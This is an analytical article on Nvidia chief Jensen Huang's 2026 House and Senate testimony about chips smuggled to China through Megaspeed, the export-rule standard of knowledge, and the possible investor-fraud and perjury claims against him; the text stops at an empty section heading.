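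Teter described Nvidia's compliance programme and the steps the company was taking to strengthen it. Nvidia said that his testimony built on Huang's and reflected its commitment to national security. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), Mast and Moolenaar praised Teter's candour but said his answers showed "a clear need for further investigation". According to the release, Moolenaar asked Teter who was responsible for the damage to Nvidia's credibility. Huang had named Teter the day before as the man in charge of compliance, but Teter did not accept that the damage was his fault.

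## What Huang admitted under oath about smuggled chips

Scott asked the first question of the hearing. According to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), he told Huang it was "apparent to most of us" that Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, and asked whether Huang believed that Megaspeed "or someone else" was smuggling them. Huang replied that, "regretfully", he did believe smugglers were moving computers "with our chips in it".

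Huang named nobody, although the question had covered Megaspeed and everyone else. He turned instead to the long supply chain between Nvidia and the data centres that use its chips. "Along the path there are sources of leakages," he said. Later in the hearing he said the leaks happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", AP reported. He had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers were not sending chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*.

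The Super Micro case makes that confidence hard to share fully. If the prosecutors are right, the trouble started with senior people at a server maker Nvidia deals with all the time, though the company's co-founder has pleaded not guilty. Megaspeed bought mostly through a server maker, but Nvidia's staff still visited its data centres. A manufacturer can sometimes know who the end buyer is even when it sells through intermediaries.

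Huang's admission was also narrow. He did not say how many chips were smuggled, when, or by what route. In the same answer he said that Nvidia could "fully comply" with the export laws and still need the government's help to protect the rest of the chain. He conceded little, because smuggling by strangers is not an offence by Nvidia. A flat denial would also have been hard to maintain two months after a broker in the Super Micro case pleaded guilty.

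The admission may matter more for future sales. Now that Huang has said under oath that smuggling is happening, Nvidia will find it harder to explain why it ignored something odd about a large buyer, even though a general belief that smuggling goes on is not knowledge about any particular order.

### The unopened boxes at Megaspeed

Huang also described Nvidia's inspections of Megaspeed's data centres. He said computers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months after reaching a data centre. At some point, he said, Nvidia got the impression that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on the no-sell list.

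Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, asked Huang about the decision to stop selling. Huang told him that Megaspeed had been reluctant "for whatever reason", according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). So either Nvidia never found out the reason or Huang did not know it.

From the outside of a closed box, an inspector can read a label and a serial number, but prosecutors in the Super Micro case say the conspirators moved those stickers from one box to another. There are innocent reasons for keeping a box shut, such as protecting expensive equipment from dust and damage before installation, or honouring a promise of privacy to a client. Still, Nvidia's staff were there to confirm that the chips had arrived and stayed, and they could not do that for machines they were not allowed to see.

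Huang's statement that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed is weaker because Megaspeed was unwilling to open some of the boxes. He told the senators that Nvidia was still investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had smuggled chips.

Reports of the hearing differ on when Huang began to have doubts. According to NPR, he learned of the government's investigation in 2024. According to *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), an AFP report published by The Straits Times, he first became aware in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips. The reports may both be accurate if he meant that he knew of the investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia's own suspicions began with the boxes a year later. But if he knew in 2024 that officials were investigating Megaspeed for diversion, he already knew then that it might be diverting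 chips.

Warren asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling. "Not that I recall," he said, adding that to his knowledge no law enforcement body had asked him to preserve or hand over records. Teter had told the House committees of an American request for Megaspeed records in late 2024. The two accounts are compatible because that request went to the company, while Warren asked about Huang himself.

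### What changed between the House and the Senate

Huang had answered many of the same questions in the House two days earlier, also under oath, and some of his answers were different.

| Subject | House, 1 December | Senate, 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling of Nvidia chips | Accepted that there was evidence of it, after repeated questions | Said in his first answer that he believed it was happening |
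| Megaspeed, in his prepared statement | It "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge" | He "did not believe" it was diverting chips to China |
| Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed | They found no evidence to support claims of smuggling | Megaspeed seemed not to want staff to look at all the boxes |
| The no-sell decision | He learned of it afterwards and did not know the reason | Teter made it after the difficulty over the boxes |
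| Chinese interest in the chips | He did not recall whether he knew that Chinese intelligence was interested | "I of course know that China" wants the most sophisticated chips |

Huang had begun to change his position on smuggling during the House interview. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he first refused to repeat his old denials and then admitted that there was evidence of smuggling. A senior House Republican said he had "recanted" (Curi, 2026, *Willful blindness*). By Thursday he was willing to admit it immediately and in public.

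*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Grilled By Senators From Both Parties* (Bourg, 2026) draws attention to Huang's new wording on Megaspeed. On Tuesday he made a claim about what Megaspeed had done, and on Thursday he made one only about what he had believed. The difference is smaller than it looks, because he had already qualified the first version with "to the best of my knowledge." A careful lawyer would also advise the change after two days of bad news, and withdrawing a claim one cannot support is not improper. But Huang soon dropped the new wording. When Warren pressed him, he said, "It is my belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China."

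Huang's answers about the no-sell list are harder to reconcile. NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) reports that he said in the House that he did not know why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. In the Senate he gave a reason, with details. Most likely, someone at Nvidia told him between the hearings, which would be normal preparation. In that case his Senate account was second-hand, and the "we" who got an impression about the boxes did not include him. If he had known all along, his House answer was wrong. Teter, who says he told Huang of the block "right away", may be able to say whether he also told him the reason.

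The two answers about the site visits are consistent. Visitors may find no evidence of smuggling because they could not see everything. But the House answer on its own is much more reassuring than the two answers together.

The last difference is partly one of scope, because the House question was about intelligence services, while in the Senate Huang wrote about China as a country, "along with every other global power". But someone who knows that a government badly wants a product can usually guess that its intelligence services want it too.

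At the hearing, Huang conceded the smuggling, the early warning about Megaspeed and the obstructed inspections. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything or broken export law. He did not say whether Megaspeed was guilty, and Nvidia was still investigating. In the House transcript, he said he did not know whether Nvidia was helping China train AI models on Blackwell chips.

### What the export rules mean by knowledge

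A company that ships a controlled chip to Shanghai without a licence has broken export rules even if it made an honest mistake. But before November 2026, the legality of a sale to Singapore or Malaysia generally depended on who owned the buyer and where the seller knew the chips were going. Nvidia's liability for chips later smuggled therefore depends largely on what it knew when it sold them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the full definition of knowledge in a 2004 notice. The term covers certainty, near-certainty and "an awareness of a high probability", which officials may infer from "conscious disregard" or "willful avoidance" of facts.

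The wording has been in the export rules since 1996. Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog on corporate law, traces the phrase "high probability" to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, an American law against bribing foreign officials, which has used it since 1988. Companies usually pay such bribes through a local agent, who gets a generous commission and isn't asked how he wins the contracts. The standard is meant to catch people who deliberately avoid finding out. According to the blog, the question in practice is what they really thought was happening.

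The bribery statute makes an exception for a person who "actually believes" that the suspected circumstance does not exist, but the definition in the export rules does not. This difference bears directly on Huang's defence. A sincere belief that Megaspeed was honest would still help Nvidia, as evidence that nobody there was aware of a high probability of diversion, but it would not automatically settle the matter, as it might in a bribery case.

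In its 2004 notice BIS also proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard, which would have let officials ask what a sensible exporter would have realised. The definition in force still lacks that standard, so carelessness alone probably doesn't count as knowledge. Incompetence, one of the two explanations Cortez Masto offered for Huang's conduct, might therefore be a defence. This is arguable, because the rules treat "reason to know" as another way of saying "know".

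In a criminal case under the Export Control Reform Act, prosecutors would have to prove a wilful violation, which broadly means showing that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving wilfulness.

Carlson and Huneke (2025), who write on export enforcement, liken the definition to a "glass onion" because it has many layers, all of them transparent. They argue that companies' legal risk under the export rules increasingly depends on it.

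### Huang's statement against that standard

In his written statement to the Senate, Huang said it was his "belief" that Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a customer it believed was sending them on to China or would do so. That claim is narrower than the legal test in several ways.

A seller can think a customer is probably honest and still disregard facts that suggest otherwise, or it can avoid forming a belief by not checking. In either case, Huang's statement could be true and the seller could still have had knowledge in the legal sense.

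The word "customer" is also ambiguous, because Nvidia's direct customer for most of Megaspeed's chips was a server maker. The sentence is only about diversion to China, not the investigators' other question of whether Megaspeed was really a Chinese company.

Nvidia may have known a good deal on that last point. The New York Times' *The most glaring contradiction in Jensen Huang’s testimony* (2026) reports that Alibaba was Megaspeed's main customer and financial backer, and that Nvidia's sales team appears to have introduced Alice Huang to Alibaba in 2022, before Megaspeed existed. A Chinese backer does not make a company Chinese, but if Nvidia made the introduction, it could hardly say it had no reason to ask who was behind the business.

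The defence holds up better for some sales than for others. For the early ones, made before Huang heard of any investigation, there is little public evidence of knowledge. Megaspeed was new and growing very fast, but so were many other cloud companies in 2023 and 2024, and demand from Chinese clients gave it an innocent reason to want so many chips. Under standing BIS guidance, exporters may normally accept a customer's account of itself unless they see a "red flag", a sign that something is wrong.

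The months after Huang learned of the investigation are harder for Nvidia to defend. An investigation does not prove wrongdoing, and many companies that officials investigate turn out to have done nothing wrong. GW Thompson Law, an American law office, raises a similar doubt about another export case, asking whether an outside tip-off that the exporter may not even have read can prove on its own that the exporter knew. Huang cannot argue that he missed the warning, because he says he knew about the investigation. It would help Nvidia if it then examined Megaspeed more closely and was satisfied, but if it kept shipping without asking questions, officials could call that conscious disregard.

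Huang's account of the boxes can support either side. Nvidia sent people to look, which is the opposite of wilful avoidance, and when Megaspeed obstructed them, Nvidia stopped selling to it. That is roughly what BIS's guidance asks of an exporter that cannot explain a red flag. But Nvidia knew about the obstruction, and from then on it could not reasonably treat Megaspeed as an ordinary buyer.

Huang did not say how long Nvidia took to act, and the disagreement over whether the block came in June or October 2025 makes this harder to establish. Nvidia's defence for this period is strong if Teter blocked Megaspeed within days of the failed inspection, but if sales continued for months, investigators will examine those sales most closely. Refusing to sell to Megaspeed directly would have been a weak defence if Nvidia had kept supplying a server maker that it knew was filling Megaspeed's orders.

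It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. Huang could testify only to his own beliefs and his impression of the company's, while the facts about Megaspeed were spread among salespeople, inspectors and lawyers. In another case, BIS charged a company called Amplifier Research with "acting with knowledge" of illegal exports. Export Law Blog, discussing that case, points out that the rules do not explain when a company knows something, or whether everything each employee knows counts as the company's knowledge. If it does, Nvidia could have known things that Huang did not. If BIS had to show that one responsible person knew enough, the inquiry would probably centre on Teter and the sales executives who dealt with Megaspeed.

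Huang assured Congress under oath that Nvidia's compliance programme meets the law while the company was still trying to find out what had happened to Megaspeed's chips. Compliance & Enforcement warns that such assurances "will backfire" if investigators later find even circumstantial evidence that a company ignored a high probability of evasion.

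## The accusation that Huang misled investors and the public

In her opening statement, which YubaNet published, Warren accused Huang of lying about China's military, chip smuggling, Megaspeed's chips and his affair. She said he had lied to his investors and had "perhaps lied to government regulators". *‘You Are Under Oath!’ Warren Warns Huang Repeatedly in Heated Exchange* (Boniello, 2026) reports that she was calling for his prosecution by the end of her questioning.

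Huang denied lying. He had made the disputed remarks to journalists between May 2025 and October 2026, when he was not under oath.

### Whether China's military would use the chips

In an interview that CNN (2025) broadcast on 13 July, Fareed Zakaria asked Huang whether he might be giving China's military and spies the best American chips. "We don't have to worry about that," Huang replied. He argued that neither country's military would build on the other's technology, because they "simply can't rely on it" when the supply could stop at any time. He added that China already had plenty of supercomputers. The next day Nvidia announced that officials had promised to license H20 sales to China.

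The opposite view was well known by then. BIS had cited China's "military-civil fusion" in its first chip rule in 2022. In a May 2025 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, Banks and Warren had warned Nvidia of the Communist Party's "long track record" of such fusion. By January 2024, journalists had also found public tenders in which Chinese military bodies bought small numbers of restricted Nvidia chips.

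Huang's argument was also weak. Washington can stop future deliveries, but chips already delivered keep working, and so do any models trained on them. In the same interview he said he wanted Chinese developers to build on American technology, although they run the same risk of losing their supply. If a company that needs tens of thousands of chips accepts that risk, a military laboratory that needs fifty may accept it too.

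To show that Huang lied rather than made a bad prediction, Warren would need evidence that he privately expected the military to use the chips, such as a warning from his own staff. Nobody has published any. Her own example, sales to companies that the Defense Department links to the Chinese military, does little to show this, because BIS began approving the H200 sales only in December 2025. By the time of his House interview, Huang was more cautious and said he would defer to the government on such matters.

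### The denials of diversion

"There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," Huang told Bloomberg in Taipei on 17 May 2025. *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (Droulers, 2025) reports that he gave two reasons: Nvidia's newest system weighed nearly two tons, and buyers watched themselves "very carefully" because they wanted to keep buying. President Trump had just decided to cancel the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had designed partly to stop diversion through third countries, and Huang welcomed the decision.

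Taken literally, the remark was wrong when he made it. Three months earlier, Singapore had charged three men with fraud over servers that the media linked to Nvidia's chips. The Information had described how smugglers fooled inspectors, and Nvidia itself had reportedly alerted the authorities to a failed scheme to send chips through Thailand. The weight of a Blackwell cabinet would not have stopped smugglers, who could deal in much smaller eight-chip servers. Prosecutors later alleged that Super Micro servers had been going to China in the weeks before Huang spoke, though there is no public evidence that he knew about the shipments.

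Huang knew that the government was investigating Megaspeed. He told the Senate he had learned of the investigation in 2024, NPR reported. He told the public that no evidence existed, when he could fairly have said that Nvidia had looked and found nothing.

Huang went further in another Bloomberg interview, saying he had "chased down every single concern", as Boniello reports. Warren dates the interview to 20 November 2025 in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). *The New York Times* had published its Megaspeed investigation six weeks earlier, and the Justice Department announced the arrests in the Florida smuggling case on the day of the interview.

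Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, had said in response to the *Times* story that Megaspeed had "no China shareholders" and that several visits to its data centres had turned up no evidence of diversion. A Commerce Department official had visited one of those data centres in 2024 and found it "suspicious", according to a shareholder's complaint described in Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Derivative Suit Names Jensen Huang, Others* (2026).

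At the hearing, Warren asked Huang whether chips had been going to China when he made these statements. He replied that the investigations he knew of "largely were related to Megaspeed", and that Nvidia had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. She asked if he was "the only CEO in the world who doesn't read front page stories", then told him, "You lied to the public and you lied to your investors." Huang replied twice, "I made statements that were truthful."

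Huang's defence is much narrower than his original claim. In May 2025 he denied "any" diversion, and in December 2026 he defended what Nvidia had believed about one customer.

The November remark is harder to defend than the one in May because Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed by then, whether the block came in June or October. Huang testified that the block followed the trouble over the unopened boxes. A company can drop a customer without proof of wrongdoing, but nobody who heard that Nvidia had followed up on every concern would have guessed that Megaspeed had kept some of its boxes closed.

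Huang changed his emphasis after the Super Micro charges. He told journalists in Taipei, "We insist our partners are compliant," and urged Super Micro to tighten its controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *After $2.5 billion Supermicro smuggling bust, Nvidia CEO urges company to fix*.

### "Counted every one"

Warren also quoted Huang as telling Bloomberg that he had counted every chip and knew where they went. The closest published remark, from a later interview on 29 October 2026, does not include a claim to know where the chips went. "We've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one," Huang said of Megaspeed, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026). (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are Nvidia's AI chips.) He thought the US government had counted them too.

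Five weeks later he testified that Megaspeed had seemed not to want Nvidia to look at all the boxes. Both statements could be true if "deployments" meant only chips that were installed and running, because Nvidia could have counted all of those and missed the chips still in their packaging. But in that case the earlier remark offered no reassurance about the chips that worried officials, which were the ones nobody had seen running.

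The count may also have been out of date. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the 2025 cut-off (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). At the average price of Megaspeed's known imports up to November 2025, that would be about 23,000 chips. Huang did not say when Nvidia had last visited, or whether Megaspeed still let Nvidia's staff in after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

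Warren claimed that "those chips" were now turning up in Shanghai, so Huang must have counted "with his eyes closed". Her claim goes beyond the evidence, because nobody has shown publicly that the Blackwell hardware in Shanghai passed through Megaspeed.

Huang's worst answer in the October interview was about Alice Huang. He described their relationship as "related to Megaspeed" and "completely normal and not unusual". Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says Ties to Company in Spy Probe* (2026) presents this as his response to the report that officials were investigating her for spying. Ten days later he apologised to his staff for being unfaithful to his wife. His answer may have been meant to protect his family rather than the share price, but it was misleading, and he knew the facts when he gave it.

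### What other senators thought

CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that some lawmakers "bluntly accused" Huang of lying about chip sales in China. Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, shared Warren's doubts about his honesty and told him, "Your judgment, your trustworthiness, your truthfulness, is coming into serious doubt today."

In his opening statement, Scott, the Republican chairman, advised Huang to think carefully before answering but did not call him a liar. "The single best defense for an innocent man is simply the truth," Scott said, according to Hendrix's transcript. He told Huang he could join "the cleanup crew or the coverup crew".

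### Whether the remarks misled officials

On 23 March 2026, four days after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges, Warren and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick. They asked him to investigate whether Huang's remarks had misled officials and influenced the decision to license chip sales to China, according to Reuters. Both remarks they quoted came from the May 2025 interview in Taipei.

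The remarks probably did not fool the Commerce Department. Its investigators had been looking at Megaspeed since 2024, and they asked Nvidia for its sales records in the same month as the interview. The administration's public case for the licences also did not depend on there being no smuggling. Senior officials may still have worried less about diversion because Huang sounded so sure, but only the department's internal papers could show that.

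Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement on a matter before a government agency, even if the speaker is not under oath. A statement is material if it is capable of influencing the agency's decision, so prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at Commerce believed Huang. But the case would be difficult because he was speaking to a reporter. The export regulations also forbid misleading BIS indirectly, through another person, in connection with an investigation or a licence, but that rule would be hard to apply to a press interview.

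Nvidia's direct statements to the government matter more. The company received requests for Megaspeed records in late 2024 and May 2025, applied for H20 and H200 licences, and sent its general counsel to speak to the head of BIS. An incomplete answer on any of those occasions could be serious if someone at Nvidia knew it was incomplete. Most of Nvidia's replies to the requests are not public.

Part of one exchange is public. According to Stanciuc, Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official that the company had cut Megaspeed off and that Alice Huang was "not as important" there as she made out. The first claim could be true despite the $787 million of later imports, because server makers or resellers could have supplied those chips without Nvidia's help. To test it, investigators would need the date of the conversation and sales records from Nvidia and the server makers. To test the claim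 about Alice Huang, they would need to know who had told the lawyer about her and what they had said. A lawyer who repeats a falsehood in good faith commits no crime, and Teter has testified that he believed Huang withheld information from him.

### The investors' case

On 9 November 2026, the day after Nvidia published Huang's apology, a small investor named Mark Kistenmacher sued him and the company in federal court in California. Associated Press' *Nvidia and Jensen Huang face shareholder lawsuit alleging investors were misled* (2026) reports that Kistenmacher wants to represent other shareholders and is seeking unspecified damages. He is challenging the failure to disclose the affair, Nvidia's statements about chip diversion, and Huang's description of the Megaspeed dealings as "normal", according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Faces Investor Lawsuit Over Jensen Huang Disclosure Claims* (2026).

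Kistenmacher amended his complaint on 13 November to cover anyone who bought Nvidia securities between 19 December 2024 and 12 November 2026, a period that includes all the remarks Warren attacked. The allegations are unproven and come largely from press reports, as Levine (2026) explains in *Nvidia Securities Class Action (NVDA)*. Kistenmacher also quotes a report that the Singapore authorities found too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence, which helps the defendants. Investors have until 8 January 2027 to ask the judge, Charles Breyer, to let them lead the case.

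He is suing under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, the main federal law against securities fraud. An investor has to prove that the defendant made a materially false or misleading statement and either knew it was misleading or was reckless about it. In the California federal courts, recklessness means that the danger of misleading people was so obvious that the speaker must have been aware of it. The investor also has to show that he relied on the statement and lost money because of it.

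Kistenmacher could probably show that the May 2025 denial was false. The military remark would be much harder to use, because courts treat a sincere opinion differently from a statement of fact. An opinion can still mislead if the speaker does not believe it or leaves out facts that undercut its basis. No such facts have emerged about Huang's view of the Chinese military.

The "counted every one" remark could qualify as a half-truth. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that silence alone does not break the rule Kistenmacher relies on, but anyone who does speak may not omit facts needed to keep the statement from being misleading. Huang had no general duty under that rule to tell investors about a love affair, but he took on more risk when he described the relationship as normal.

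A statement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and China is important to Nvidia's investors. Warren made this point in her letter of 1 June 2026 to Teter and to Brooke Seawell, who chaired the board's audit committee. She contrasted Huang's claim that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had "dropped to zero" with an estimate by the short seller Culper Research that China still drove more than 20 per cent of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 financial year, partly through smuggling. Even if the true figure is half that, stricter enforcement could cost Nvidia many billions of dollars.

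Warren's best argument against Huang is that he must have known about the smuggling because it was on the front page. That argument could weaken the investors' case, because Nvidia's lawyers can argue that investors already had the news and were not deceived by his denials. The investors would do better to concentrate on what only Nvidia knew, such as the boxes and the decision to stop selling to Megaspeed.

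Huang's state of mind is the hardest thing to prove. Under a 1995 law, the investors must describe facts that make deliberate or reckless deception at least as likely as any innocent explanation, usually before they can demand the company's documents. The House committees have helped them by publishing two long transcripts of sworn testimony. Teter says he told Huang "right away" about the Megaspeed block. If he did, Huang knew about it when he assured Bloomberg in November 2025 that he had chased down every concern. If Huang learned of it "quite a bit later", as he told the House, he may have believed what he told Bloomberg. It is also unclear when he first heard about the boxes.

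In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers California let investors proceed with a similar lawsuit against Huang, which claimed he had hidden how much Nvidia depended on cryptocurrency miners. The judges gave weight to former employees' accounts of how closely he followed sales data. Such witnesses would be valuable again, because Huang now says he could not recall basic facts about Megaspeed.

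The investors also have to connect their losses to the false statements. Nvidia's shares fell 4 to 5.5 per cent on each of 9, 10 and 12 November, but the news on those days was about Alice Huang, the board's investigation and Jensen Huang's resignation. This fits the claim about the hidden affair better than the claim about smuggling. The shares jumped by more than 30 per cent when he returned. The 1995 law limits damages using the average share price over the 90 days after the truth comes out, so a lasting recovery could leave investors who kept their shares with little to claim.

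Another shareholder, Steve Schnipper, sued Huang, Kress and Nvidia's current and former directors on 18 November. The suit is derivative, meaning that he is suing on Nvidia's behalf and any damages would go to the company. According to Bot Mutiny, Schnipper says Nvidia's financial reports and its proxy statements, the papers that shareholders receive before they vote, were misleading from October 2025 onwards. He also accuses the defendants of breaching their duties to the company, and wants changes to how Nvidia is run.

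Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair* describes a suit accusing directors and executives of making $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring warning signs about the affair. Share sales can suggest a motive for hiding bad news, but they are much weaker evidence if the sellers set the dates in advance, as executives often do.

In its annual report of 25 February 2026, Nvidia warned investors in general terms that legal or regulatory violations "could result in fines, criminal sanctions against us" and damage to its reputation. Warren quoted the passage in her June letter. A warning about what could happen may mislead if the company knows it has already happened. No authority had found that Nvidia broke the export rules, so the warning was probably accurate, but it did not mention Megaspeed. Warren also asked in the letter what records the audit committee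 had seen to support the claim of "no evidence". The answer would show whether anyone on the board had checked the claim.

### Perjury

Huang's December testimony could be perjury, but his interviews cannot, because he was not under oath when he gave them. Under the general perjury law, prosecutors would have to prove that he made a material statement under oath that he did not believe to be true. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

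Huang's answers to Warren do little to support the accusation. She asked him for a yes or no on whether he had counted every chip and knew where they went, and he said only that he had made truthful statements, without saying which ones. When she pressed him again, he cited "the context of your question". In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury even if the witness means it to mislead. The justices expected the questioner to keep asking until the witness gave a clear answer, which Warren tried to do without success.

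Huang's statement that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips is clearer, but prosecutors would have to show that he believed it had. They could do that with an email in which he said so, but not just by proving he knew that others suspected Megaspeed.

Huang's disagreement with Teter about the no-sell decision looks more promising for a prosecutor, because both men gave definite answers under oath about the same event. But federal courts have long refused to convict under the general perjury law on the testimony of one witness alone, so besides Teter's testimony, prosecutors would need a second witness or independent evidence, such as a message or a note of the conversation. Huang says he routinely deletes his messages, but Teter or someone else at Nvidia may have kept a copy. Such a record could also help the investors by showing whether Huang knew about the block when he spoke to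 Bloomberg in November 2025.

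## Questions about Huang's judgment and Nvidia's safeguards

Some senators asked how Huang could have noticed nothing wrong at Megaspeed, a customer that US officials were investigating, even if his account of the company was true. Huang described changes that he said would make Nvidia more careful.

### The warning signs

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, pressed Jensen Huang hardest about Alice Huang. A year earlier, Kennedy had skipped a private meeting with the CEO because he didn't consider him "an objective, credible source" on chip sales to China, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Senators baffled by Jensen Huang's non-answers on Alice Huang*. Kennedy opened by complaining that the CEO had been joking about the affair in public. The day before, Jensen Huang had told an Nvidia conference in Washington, "I missed Nvidia for like two weeks."

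Kennedy then listed what he thought should have worried Jensen Huang: Alice Huang was buying billions of dollars' worth of chips, on which Kennedy said Nvidia made a 75 per cent profit margin; her data centres mainly served companies that the Defense Department considers linked to China's military; and she wanted a sexual relationship with him. Jensen Huang answered, "No red flags from our work with Megaspeed was ever raised to me," and Kennedy asked whether he thought Elvis was still alive.

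Kennedy's list relies partly on hindsight. Megaspeed's main customer was reportedly Alibaba, which is on the Defense Department's 2026 list, but that list may have come out after the affair ended. Huang's answer was narrower than a plain no because it covered only warnings about Megaspeed that somebody had brought to him.

Even so, his answer is hard to reconcile with other testimony. Huang said the affair lasted from late 2024 to late 2025 or early 2026, CBS News reported. He also said he learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed, so he probably knew this for nearly the whole affair. Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told the House that Huang met the woman in 2025 to discuss Singapore's investigation of her, and that he heard "right away" that Nvidia should stop selling to Megaspeed.

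None of these warnings concerned espionage. Officials investigate many companies over exports without suspecting their executives of spying, and the FBI reportedly does not think the intelligence shows that Alice Huang is a Chinese agent. But Jensen Huang could see a problem without suspecting espionage, because a secret affair with a customer's executive is a conflict of interest, especially when the customer is under investigation.

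Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that love or ideology had motivated the sales. He thought Huang had "sold out your country" to keep Nvidia's share price high, according to *‘You Sold Out Your Country’* (Badash, 2026). Gallego allowed that Huang might not have done it on purpose but said Huang "knew something was going on". Profit is a simpler explanation for the sales than the affair, since Megaspeed was already a large customer before the affair began. The profit motive does not establish what Huang knew, though it gave him a reason not to look too closely.

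Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, blamed arrogance rather than naivety, but she was talking about China policy, not Alice Huang. Mollman and Feldman report that Jensen Huang had told her older American chips should compete abroad if the government allowed it, a position she called "totally unacceptable". The administration partly shares his support for legal sales, so it is weaker evidence of poor judgment than his handling of Megaspeed. Catherine Cortez Masto, the Nevada Democrat who had asked whether he was wilfully blind or incompetent, questioned both his judgment and his honesty.

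### What Huang told, and whom

In his written statement, Huang said that he had never given Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information. He also said that during their dealings he had not believed she was a spy or intelligence asset, and that the government had never given him a defensive briefing about her.

Kennedy asked whether she had ever had unsupervised access to his phone and computer. Huang said no, but admitted that he should have been more careful. "What was the first clue, Sherlock?" Kennedy replied (Kanchwala, 2026). House Republicans had suggested after Huang's interview that she did have such access, though they later softened the claim. An examination of the devices might show whether anyone copied files from them, but it would not show what the two discussed. An intelligence service can use even details that Huang might not have thought confidential, such as his travel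 plans or his opinion of an official.

Huang also conceded that he had not reported the relationship to Nvidia's board or to the government, according to AP. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, asked whether he had misled the directors. Huang replied that he had not volunteered information about his affairs and that the directors had not asked him directly until recently. Ricketts told him, "I don't believe a single word that you say," and wanted to subpoena the directors. On Fox News the previous Sunday, Ricketts had said that Huang had "no credibility" and that Nvidia should have fired him (Mollman, 2026, *GOP senator set to grill Nvidia CEO*).

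Huang's defence to Ricketts is weak. The directors could hardly have asked about an affair they had no reason to suspect, and Huang was the person best placed to tell them that a customer's executive had a personal hold on him. His silence also affected what Nvidia told the public. Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, read out the company's statement of 29 October 2026, which described its dealings with Alice Huang as not unusual. Huang replied that he had told nobody at Nvidia about the sexual relationship, including his own spokesperson. So the staff who wrote the statement may have believed it, while the chief executive knew what it left out.

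Since 2017, a federal directive has required people with access to classified information to tell the government about continuing intimate relationships with foreign nationals. Huang should have reported the affair if he had such access at the time. Otherwise, he probably had no legal duty to report it, although telling the FBI would still have been sensible for someone in his position.

The lack of a briefing helps him more. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *Nvidia CEO says he never reported affair that raised Chinese spying concerns*, report his claim that officials never warned him she might have ties to Chinese intelligence. If intelligence agencies were following her contacts from early 2025, someone might have thought to warn the head of the most important American chip company. But the agencies may not have known about the affair, or they may have doubted that she was an agent or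 feared that he would tell her. Huang had also made a warning less likely by not reporting the affair.

Kennedy also asked whether Huang had had an affair with a senior Nvidia employee who reported to him. "Yes, sir, I did," Huang said, acknowledging it publicly for the first time. He said she still worked for the company, though press reports the day before had described her as on leave. Huang told Kennedy that he had broken Nvidia's code of conduct and had resigned without the board asking him to, his first direct answer to reports that the directors had forced him out.

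### The new posts

On 30 November, the day before the House interview, Nvidia announced a wider compliance programme. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the programme marked a shift from the company's opposition to tighter controls. Huang described the programme to the senators and told them he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics".

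| Change | Who is in charge | What it could improve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief compliance officer | Reports to Huang and the board | Can take a doubtful sale to the directors | Needs access to server makers' sales, not just Nvidia's own |
| Vice president of global intelligence | Works with the export control team | Could help staff recognise front companies and foreign intelligence methods | Has no access to secret government reports unless officials share them |
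| National security and export control committee | Independent directors | Can question executives regularly | Depends on what executives disclose |
| Chief security officer | Now reports directly to Huang | Can get quicker decisions on security | Would have to police his own boss |

The compliance officer is probably the most useful of these appointments. Nvidia already had a team that vetted sales and looked for red flags, and it eventually stopped selling to Megaspeed. But Teter indicated that Nvidia might not have told the server makers in Southeast Asia about the block. A compliance officer with authority over those indirect sales could close that gap. On 30 November, the company was still considering outside candidates for the job.

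The change to the security chief's position is odder. Reporting directly to the chief executive usually gives a security officer more influence, but in this case the risk came from the chief executive's own contacts and devices, and a subordinate may hesitate to ask his boss about his sexual relationships. A direct line to the board committee would help more, as would requiring executives to disclose personal relationships with customers to someone other than the chief executive, although Huang had already broken Nvidia's existing code of conduct.

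### How software can check where a chip is

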